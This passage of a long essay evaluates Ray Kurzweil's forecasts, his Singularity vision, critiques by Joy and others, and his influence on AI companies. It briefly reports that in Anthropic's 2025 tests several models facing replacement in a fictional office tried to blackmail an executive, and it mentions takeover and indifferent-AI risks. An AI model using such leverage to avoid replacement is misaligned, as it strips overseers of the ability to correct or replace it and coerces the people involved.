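Here E is energy and h is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by E = mc², so it could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that limit it would have to be hotter than the centre of the Sun, so Kurzweil settled on 10⁴² for a kilogram at ordinary temperatures. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives his estimate for the whole universe as 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, or about ten billion for every atom.

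The physics behind Lloyd's limit on computing speed is sound, but nobody knows how to build computronium. Heat is one obstacle. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. If each of the 10⁵⁰ calculations a second that Kurzweil forecast for 2099 erased one bit, they would require the power of about 750 suns. He proposed reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. Engineers have demonstrated it in small circuits, but nobody has built a large computer that way.

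The speed of light is another obstacle to this expansion. In 2001 Kurzweil expected the expansion to approach that speed quickly, and thought a sufficiently intelligent civilisation might find shortcuts through space. The fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, reached 0.064% of the speed of light by falling towards the Sun. At that speed it would take about 6,600 years to reach the nearest other star.

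Even expansion at the speed of light would end the exponential growth in resources. After t years, a civilisation could have reached at most a sphere of this volume:

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

The volume doubles whenever the elapsed time increases by 26%. After 1,000 years, the next doubling would take 260 years, and after 100,000 years it would take 26,000. The law of accelerating returns would therefore fail in the epoch it is supposed to bring about. A galaxy also could not think as one mind, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. And because the universe's expansion is speeding up, about 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach.

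*Machines of Loving Grace* also objects to the plan on moral grounds, calling it the end of nature. Kurzweil has suggested that 0.01% of all matter would be enough, giving 10⁸⁶ calculations a second. In the solar system, 0.01% is about 33 times the mass of the Earth. Jupiter could supply far more than that, so the Earth could survive if whoever was in charge wanted it to.

### Are we alone?

Kurzweil concludes that humanity is probably the most advanced civilisation in the universe, because astronomers see no sign of any other. He assumes that within two centuries of developing radio, any species reaches the point where its intelligence spreads outward at almost the speed of light. If there were millions of civilisations, they would have started at very different times, so many would be millions of years ahead of us and their activity should be obvious.

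Radio searches for alien civilisations have covered very little of what could be searched. In 2018 Jason Wright and colleagues compared the fraction covered so far to a hot tub's worth of water out of all the Earth's oceans. But Kurzweil's argument does not depend on radio, because a civilisation that used most of its galaxy's starlight would give off detectable heat. Wright's group had earlier searched about 100,000 galaxies for this heat and found no clear case.

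That is decent evidence that galaxy-sized civilisations are rare. It does not show that we are alone, because other civilisations might destroy themselves, stay at home or find travel between stars too hard. If one of these is the usual outcome, Kurzweil's forecast is less likely to be right. The silence also cannot confirm his law, because his explanation of it relies on the law.

His conclusion may be right for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on the law of accelerating returns. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord accounted for how little scientists know about the origin of life, and found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

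### Bill Joy and the machines that copy themselves

In 1998 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and left with part of Kurzweil's next book, which alarmed him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a new way because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that a small group might one day make a deadly replicator using knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities needed to build a nuclear bomb.

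The best-known version of this danger is "grey goo", a mass of runaway nanobots that consume all living things. Kurzweil estimated in 2005 how fast it could grow. He put the carbon atoms in living things at 10⁴⁵ and those in a nanobot at a million, and assumed that a nanobot could copy itself in 100 seconds:

10⁴⁵ ÷ 10⁶ = 10³⁹ nanobots, or about 130 doublings

130 × 100 seconds = 3.6 hours

Living things contain about 3 × 10⁴⁰ carbon atoms, but correcting this figure reduces the number of doublings by only about 15. Kurzweil noted that the nanobots would take longer in practice because they would have to spread around the world. They would also produce heat. Robert Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months, and that faster ones would be easier to detect. Since Drexler's nanofactory would not need free-roaming replicators,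 someone would probably have to make grey goo on purpose.

Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment. He doubted that defences would work. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of defensive nanobots, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he thought banning whole fields would deny treatment to sick people and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment, and replicators would have to get their instructions from a central server. He also wanted regulation, technical defences and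 some computer surveillance. The futurist Max More had already rejected Joy's proposal as unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

History partly supports both sides. Joy's main precedent was the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which followed the United States' decision to give up its own. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons, which is consistent with Kurzweil's argument. But narrow relinquishment can attract wide support. In 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because immune systems might not recognise them, and some of these scientists had themselves worked towards making such cells.

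In his most hopeful comparison, Kurzweil wrote that computer viruses cause damage worth less than 0.1 percent of the benefits of computers, and that people would respond far more seriously to a deadly replicator. The world responded seriously to Covid-19 and had vaccines in under a year, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic still caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. People can also restore a computer from a backup, so the small average loss from computer viruses offers little reassurance about a replicator that could kill everyone.

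Joy also quoted Kurzweil's estimate that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through", which is a high estimate of the danger for an optimist.

### Joining the machines

Fortune (2017) asked Kurzweil about Elon Musk's warning that AI threatens humanity's existence. He replied that technology had always been "a double-edged sword", like fire, which warmed people but also burned down their houses. His more specific answer is that humans will merge with AI. "It won't be us versus AI," he told TWiT, a technology podcast network. In his 2005 book, he had argued that AI would reflect human values because it would develop within human society, so the best protection was to strengthen values such as liberty and tolerance.

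Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, separates two events that people often confuse, one in which machines become far more intelligent than people and another in which people use technology to become far more intelligent themselves. Kurzweil's reassurance holds only if the gains in human intelligence keep up with those in machine intelligence.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the merger of humans with AI in 2045, 16 years later. If computing power doubled every year during that gap, machines would become about 65,000 times more powerful. Even at the sixteen-month doubling rate in his latest book, they would become about 4,000 times more powerful. As of late 2026, AI is much closer to his schedule than brain interfaces are. AI systems write software and prove theorems, while brain implants are still mainly in trials for people with paralysis. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher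 who studies the risks of AI, argued in 2014 that machines would probably reach superintelligence well before brain implants could provide it. People would then have to control powerful AI for years without the protection of a merger.

Safety researchers also doubt that intelligence brings good values with it. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. As Eden explains, researchers worry mainly about AI being indifferent to people, rather than hating them. An indifferent AI might use the Earth's matter for something else. One obvious use is the computronium of Kurzweil's sixth epoch, which would help with almost any goal.

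Kurzweil is partly right about where AI gets its values. Language models learn a great deal about what people care about from human writing, but that writing also includes deceit and cruelty. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies faced replacement in a fictional office, and many tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Merging people with AI would not remove this problem, because an enhanced person could be far more dangerous than an ordinary one.

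### A religion in technical language?

Many critics have described the Singularity as a religious idea. The philosopher John Gray wrote in 2011 that it echoes myths in which a world-changing event is about to interrupt history. Alex Beam of The Boston Globe compared it in 2005 to the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven in the last days. Others call it "the rapture of the nerds".

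Kurzweil's ideas do resemble religion, and he has encouraged the comparison. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, qualities that people describe God as having without limit, and he called freeing the mind from biology "an essential spiritual quest". According to Fisher and Severini, he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

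Kurzweil replies that he uses words such as "destiny" only to describe where technology is going, and that he expects it to get there because of commercial incentives. At his speech recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better. Customers would pay only about a quarter of the price for the previous version, and he could not give away the one before that. He thinks that millions of such small improvements will lead to human-level machines and beyond, and that stopping them would mean repealing capitalism.

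That is a fair reply to the charge that Kurzweil's ideas are religious, because a forecast can resemble a myth, or comfort the person who makes it, and still be true. The resemblance is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, especially where his hopes are strongest. But some of his claims can't be tested against any evidence, such as the claim that evolution is the purpose of life.

Fisher and Severini make a stronger objection about inevitability. They argue that no one can be certain AI will transform society without showing that nonbiological intelligence is possible, that history will keep following its past pattern, and that progress will stay exponential. Recent AI has made the first much easier to accept but has not settled the other two. They add that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that expect AI to arrive race to build it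 first.

Kurzweil told Fortune that the world wars and the Great Depression had no effect on technology's "very smooth trajectories". But people had to keep funding that progress. Economists at Stanford and MIT found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. When governments stopped funding faster travel, progress stopped, and the speed record that the Apollo 10 astronauts set in 1969 stood for more than half a century.

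Kurzweil's commercial argument is strongest for improvements that customers will soon pay for, such as better speech recognition or a drug that slows ageing. It is much weaker for the sixth epoch, because anyone who invested in converting the far side of the galaxy would wait well over 100,000 years for a return.

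## How the dated forecasts have scored and why they carried weight

Nobody can yet check Kurzweil's forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s, but the dates for many of his earlier ones have passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil gives himself 86% on the forecasts for 2009. Others have scored his forecasts between 7% and 42%, depending on which ones they chose and how they interpreted them.

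### Who counted what

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108, and that 102 of them were correct or soon would be, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil had counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in the same book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% success rate combines the first two groups.

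Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised a larger independent test. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine volunteers marked 172 statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their marks, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were weakly false or false, and the rest were undecided. A second group, on a volunteering website called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% of marks true or weakly true and 57% weakly false or false. Its members chose which statements to mark, so their result is less reliable.

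Armstrong set out his rules in a companion piece to *Assessing Kurzweil*. A forecast had to contain information that people in 1999 could have benefited from knowing. Armstrong gave Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt for ambiguous wording, but he didn't penalize obvious forecasts, and he allowed until the end of 2011 for each forecast to come true.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to ignore any effects of Covid-19. Thirty-four people made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements. About 12% of the judgements rated a statement true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and just over half false.

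The programmer Dan Luu was even stricter. In 2022 he took a list of Kurzweil's forecasts from Wikipedia, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and asked whether each was true as written. He judged 4 of the 59 he could grade to be true, or 7%.

| Scorer | Forecasts | Fully right | Fully or nearly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 82% | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 78% | 86% |
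| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 27% | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | – | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 for 2019 | 12% | 24% |
| Luu | 59 for 1985 to 2019 | 7% | – |

Armstrong's percentages are shares of judgements, not shares of forecasts. Luu noted that averaging the 2019 marks for each statement puts only 3 of the 105 closest to "true". This measure is harsh, because a few dissenters can pull a statement's average away from "true". But they can also pull it away from "false", and 32 statements still averaged at least 4.5, where 5 means false.

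Kurzweil and Armstrong scored the 2009 forecasts differently mainly because they disagreed about what the forecasts meant and how much of each one had to be right. Their treatment of late forecasts explains little of the difference, since Armstrong allowed two extra years, about as much as Kurzweil allowed himself.

### One forecast, four verdicts

Kurzweil predicted that cables would be "disappearing" in 2009, and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless.

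| Way of scoring | Verdict on the cables forecast | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a trend in the right direction is enough | Correct | 1 out of 1 |
| Armstrong: partial credit on a five-point scale | Weakly true | Counts towards the 42% but not the 27% |
| One mark for each device | Microphones right, displays wrong, the other three mostly wrong | 1 out of 5 |
| Luu: true as written | False | 0 out of 1 |

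Kurzweil and the people who assessed his forecast about cables largely agreed on how many cables there were. Kurzweil argued that he had never said they would be gone by 2009. Armstrong saw an office full of them but accepted that wireless parts had become more common. A reader of Armstrong's first, smaller test gave the device-by-device marks. Luu thought that cables were still nowhere near disappearing in 2022.

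When grading his own forecasts, Kurzweil usually chose the most generous reading. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he called this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk and suggesting that each processor core could count as a computer. He had also predicted "continuous economic expansion" in the decade to 2009, apart from "occasional corrections". The decade ended in the worst recession since the 1930s, but he marked the forecast correct because the American economy was 21% larger than in 1999. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes had found most of the 2009 forecasts wrong, and named a similar claim about economic expansion as its favourite.

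In IEEE Spectrum, the science journalist John Rennie argued that such readings leave the forecasts with little content. Kurzweil had told the TED conference in 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear", with images written directly onto the retina. Rennie pointed out that if Kurzweil only meant that phones and other small devices would do more of the work, BlackBerrys and other smartphones had already been on sale since at least 2002. Rennie also found Kurzweil taking two positions on cancer in the 1999 book. In the main text, Kurzweil suggested that drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer. In a dialogue, a character from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he was not willing to predict that.

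Kurzweil complained, fairly, that critics who list only his misses prove very little. But a complete count can mislead too, because the total depends on how the scorer divides the text into separate predictions. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is wrong if scored as a single forecast but half right if scored as two, even though anyone could have predicted the part about local roads. In his own review, Kurzweil also counted himself correct twice for predicting that a satisfactory virtual sense of touch would not yet exist and that its absence would keep virtual sex out of the mainstream.

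Many of the forecasts also depend on one another. If chips keep improving, a dozen forecasts about small, light and powerful computers are likely to come true together, so the 147 forecasts provide far fewer than 147 independent tests.

Even so, 42% is a respectable score, because a detailed forecast can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Luu was less impressed, because the few forecasts he accepted as correct tended to be safe ones, such as that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019.

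### Did the dates stand for decades?

Kurzweil's other defence is that he specified his forecasts by decade, so a few years' delay should not count as failure. He had expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second in 2009. IBM was already building Sequoia, which reached that peak speed in 2012. Kurzweil says his critics had thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by two or three years.

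That is reasonable for Sequoia, but too lenient as a general rule, because a ten-year forecast with ten years' tolerance is very hard to get wrong. It also conflicts with his reason for forecasting, which was that inventions fail when their timing is off. Rennie noted that anyone who had launched a product in the 1990s based on Kurzweil's predictions of driverless cars or translating telephones could have been in trouble. A delay would matter even more to people who expect to survive because of the life-extension technologies he predicts.

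### Which forecasts for 2019 failed

Armstrong later published *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, a table of the average mark for each 2019 statement and how much the assessors disagreed about it. They gave their highest mark to the forecast that a human underclass would still be an issue, and their next highest to the forecast that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made. The privacy forecast was perceptive for 1999, but neither forecast required technology that did not already exist.

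The assessors agreed unanimously about only five statements, all of which they marked false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images, projected into the eyes by special lenses, so realistic that people could not tell whether someone was physically in the room. He also expected a convincing artificial sense of touch, covering the whole body, to be widely available. People would use it for medical examinations and for sex, which they would often prefer to have this way even when their partner was nearby.

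Splitting his predictions hurt Kurzweil here, since one failed technology produced several failed forecasts. But the technology did fail, despite heavy investment. Meta has lost more than $60 billion on virtual and augmented reality since 2020. Its headsets have sold in the millions, mainly for games, but they provide sight and sound with little more than vibration for touch. Mojo Vision, a Californian company, built a prototype contact lens with a display but stopped developing it in 2023. Kurzweil thought that businesses would keep improving any technology customers wanted, but in this case their spending has not produced what he described.

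The table below sorts some of the other 2019 forecasts by subject and follows them to the present.

| Subject | Forecast for 2019 | By 2019 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | People routinely use translating machines in conversation | Beginning | Common on phones and earphones |
| AI | Computers make their own art and music in every field | Mostly experiments | Commonplace |
| AI and transport | Computers do most of the driving | No | Driverless taxis in a number of cities |
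| Computer hardware | Three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes are the main type of circuit | No | No |
| Computer hardware | Spinning hard disks have disappeared | No | No; data centres still rely on them |
| Virtual reality | Convincing touch over the whole body | No | No |
| Nanotechnology | Factories begin to use nanoengineered machines | No | No |
| Brain science | Engineers copy the brain's methods into artificial neural networks | A few general ideas | AI has advanced mostly by other means |
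| Disability | Glasses describe the world aloud to blind people | A few products | Ordinary camera glasses can do it |
| Health | Life expectancy is over 100 | No | No |

The technologies that Kurzweil's later world depends on did worse than the rest. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his forecast of a life expectancy over 100 with the actual American figure of 78.9 years. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* had the impression that Kurzweil was much better at predicting software than hardware or biology, and the table supports this. He also overestimated some ordinary electronics, so the split is not simply between near and distant technologies. Software can spread to a billion phones soon after it works, while a new kind of circuit needs new factories and a medical treatment needs years of trials.

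### Late or wrong?

If Kurzweil's forecasts all came true a few years late, his account of the future would be sound and only his timetable would need changing. When Armstrong published the 2019 results, readers suggested that Kurzweil's dates might be about ten years too early, in which case most of the forecasts should be true by 2029. They also suggested that progress might take twice as long as he expected, in which case most should be true by 2039.

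So far neither pattern fits. The AI forecasts have caught up quickly, some within about five years. Life expectancy has barely changed, and in the United States it was 79.0 years in 2024. At that rate, another ten or twenty years would not be enough for the forecast to come true. Convincing virtual touch and factory nanomachines are also a long way off. The closest nanotechnology has come is laboratory devices such as the swimming robot from Pennsylvania and Michigan.

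Counting a forecast as correct but late can also hide an error about how it would come true. Kurzweil expected cars to drive themselves with the help of sensors and communication devices built into the roads. The driverless taxis now in service rely mainly on their own sensors, detailed maps and neural networks, so they can use ordinary streets. A city that had acted on his forecast in 1999 might have spent a great deal on road equipment that these taxis don't need.

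Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance. In 2020 the pandemic, not the law of accelerating returns, made both forecasts temporarily true in many countries almost overnight. The technology already existed, but people had mostly chosen not to use it. People can also reject a technology that works, and trends in computing power don't show whether they will adopt it.

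Later successes are weak evidence because most of the forecasts, once true, stay true. Almost any prediction of technical progress will therefore score better if the scorer waits long enough.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important dated forecast has held up far better than average. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

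In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet against Kurzweil, with $20,000 at stake for a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, feelings and experiences that nobody has written down. The two men agreed on a demanding test in which each of three judges talks for two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it overall as at least as human as two of the three people.

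Kurzweil allowed for a near miss in a film he made about the Singularity, in which an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but says his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct". This is persuasive, because missing by four years on a thirty-year forecast would be a remarkable achievement, especially when many people doubted that an AI would ever pass.

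AI already passes easier versions of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Two hours with a determined judge would be much harder, because the machine would have to stay consistent and avoid showing more knowledge than a person would have.

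Passing for human is also now a poor measure of ability. The best AI systems can finish many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They still make mistakes that few people would, particularly about what is in a picture, and robots are still clumsy at most household work. Kurzweil told the Guardian in 2024 that by human level he meant the ability of the most skilled people in a given field. He expected AI to reach this "in most respects" by 2029, though it might need a few more years for things like film scripts and original philosophy. By that definition his forecast could come true on time, but people could still disagree about what counts as "in most respects".

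Few experts agreed with him at first. Kurzweil has often recalled that when Stanford gathered specialists to discuss his forecast, most expected what he predicted to take about a century. A poll at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research gives some independent support for this account. In it, 41% of respondents said computers would take more than 50 years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

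But expert opinion was not a very good guide. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. Their 2012 paper also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts', which became a popular reason for ignoring all such forecasts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

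Opinion has since moved a long way towards Kurzweil, whose date once looked absurdly early but is now within the normal range of disagreement. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a smaller panel about a different milestone, AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming it happens this century. Many people at the leading AI companies expect something similar by about 2030.

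### What success in AI would prove

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for one of the best long-range technology forecasts anyone has made. That would not show that he is also right about nanobots in the 2030s, because the AI forecast relied directly on his best-supported trend and the nanobot forecasts do not. Cheaper computing made larger neural networks possible, so AI could advance without the brain scans he had predicted.

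No comparable trend leads to a molecular assembler or a cure for ageing. Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts for AI and life expectancy are a useful comparison because he made both in the same book by much the same method. AI was a few years behind his schedule, while life expectancy was more than twenty years short of his figure. Someone who had trusted his health forecasts because of his record on computers would have been badly misled.

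A better argument for a connection is that Kurzweil's schedule relies on AI to speed up the other fields. If AI had stalled, his dates for nanobots and ageing would be almost hopeless. Its success removes one major reason to reject those dates, but other reasons remain.

### From a forecaster to a movement

Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster has helped his wider vision reach people who might otherwise have ignored it. The most useful endorsement came from Bill Gates, who called him "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". The publisher used the quote to promote his 2005 book, which also covers nanobots, uploading and the waking of the universe. Gates had praised only his forecasts about AI, and in 2005 nobody could yet score his forecasts for 2009.

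The 86% figure spread in a similar way. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who works with Kurzweil, later wrote that Kurzweil had made 147 predictions "since the 1990's" with a "stunning" accuracy of 86%. The figure came from a review of one book's forecasts for 2009, but Diamandis presented it as a record of Kurzweil's whole career. Other writers repeated the number, often without mentioning that Kurzweil had scored the forecasts himself.

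Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University in California in 2008 to teach people about technologies that improve exponentially. It was never a conventional university, and by 2010 it was charging $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and $25,000 for a ten-week course. IEEE Spectrum argued that the school depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision, which was a good reason to check his forecasts. The school has since taught thousands of business leaders and officials, but nobody has measured how many of them came to believe in the Singularity or acted differently as a result.

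Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had helped persuade him that computing would grow exponentially for decades and make human-level AI possible. Legg has since become known for a forecast similar to Kurzweil's, an even chance of human-level AI by 2028.

DeepMind also benefited from the Singularity Summits, conferences that Kurzweil started at Stanford in 2006 with the investor Peter Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 meeting and approached Thiel there, who became one of DeepMind's first major investors. Google bought the company in 2014.

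Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which ran the Summits, was the first organisation to work mainly on the danger that advanced AI might escape human control. Kurzweil was a director for a time and his fame brought it an audience, but its central ideas did not come from him. Yudkowsky had taken up the Singularity as a teenager after reading Vernor Vinge, and in 2007 he explained that Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's event horizon and Kurzweil's smooth curves were three separate claims that partly contradicted each other. The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University at the end of 2012 and soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Several of the people who later scored Kurzweil's forecasts, including Armstrong, came from the community around it.

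People later used those scores in arguments about AI risk. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who was helping the foundation Open Philanthropy direct large donations to AI safety, reviewed the record of several past futurists to see whether long-range forecasting was worth attempting. Using Armstrong's results, he put Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objected that Karnofsky had treated percentages of judgements as percentages of forecasts and had rounded up in Kurzweil's favour. The dispute mattered because people were using such forecasts to decide where to spend money.

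Google hired Kurzweil in 2012, which made him look like an insider. He had asked Larry Page, then the chief executive, to support a company he wanted to start based on *How to Create a Mind*, and Page persuaded him to do the work at Google. His team there helped develop the short replies that Gmail suggests. News reports often mentioned his job at Google when introducing his predictions about immortality, but Google had not endorsed those predictions.

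Leaders of today's AI companies often sound like Kurzweil when they talk about health. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI could help bring about the end of disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Sam Altman of OpenAI invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy life.

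These men did not necessarily get their similar hopes from Kurzweil. De Grey and others were promoting radical life extension at the same time, and anyone who expects machines to outdo the best scientists is likely to expect faster medicine too. Hassabis can also point to AlphaFold, which his company built. Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, bases his estimate on how much faster biologists might work with millions of expert AI assistants, and he allows for experiments and clinical trials that nobody can rush. His forecast does not use Kurzweil's growth curves, so Kurzweil's record on his forecasts for 2009 and 2019 is weak evidence of whether Amodei's will come true.
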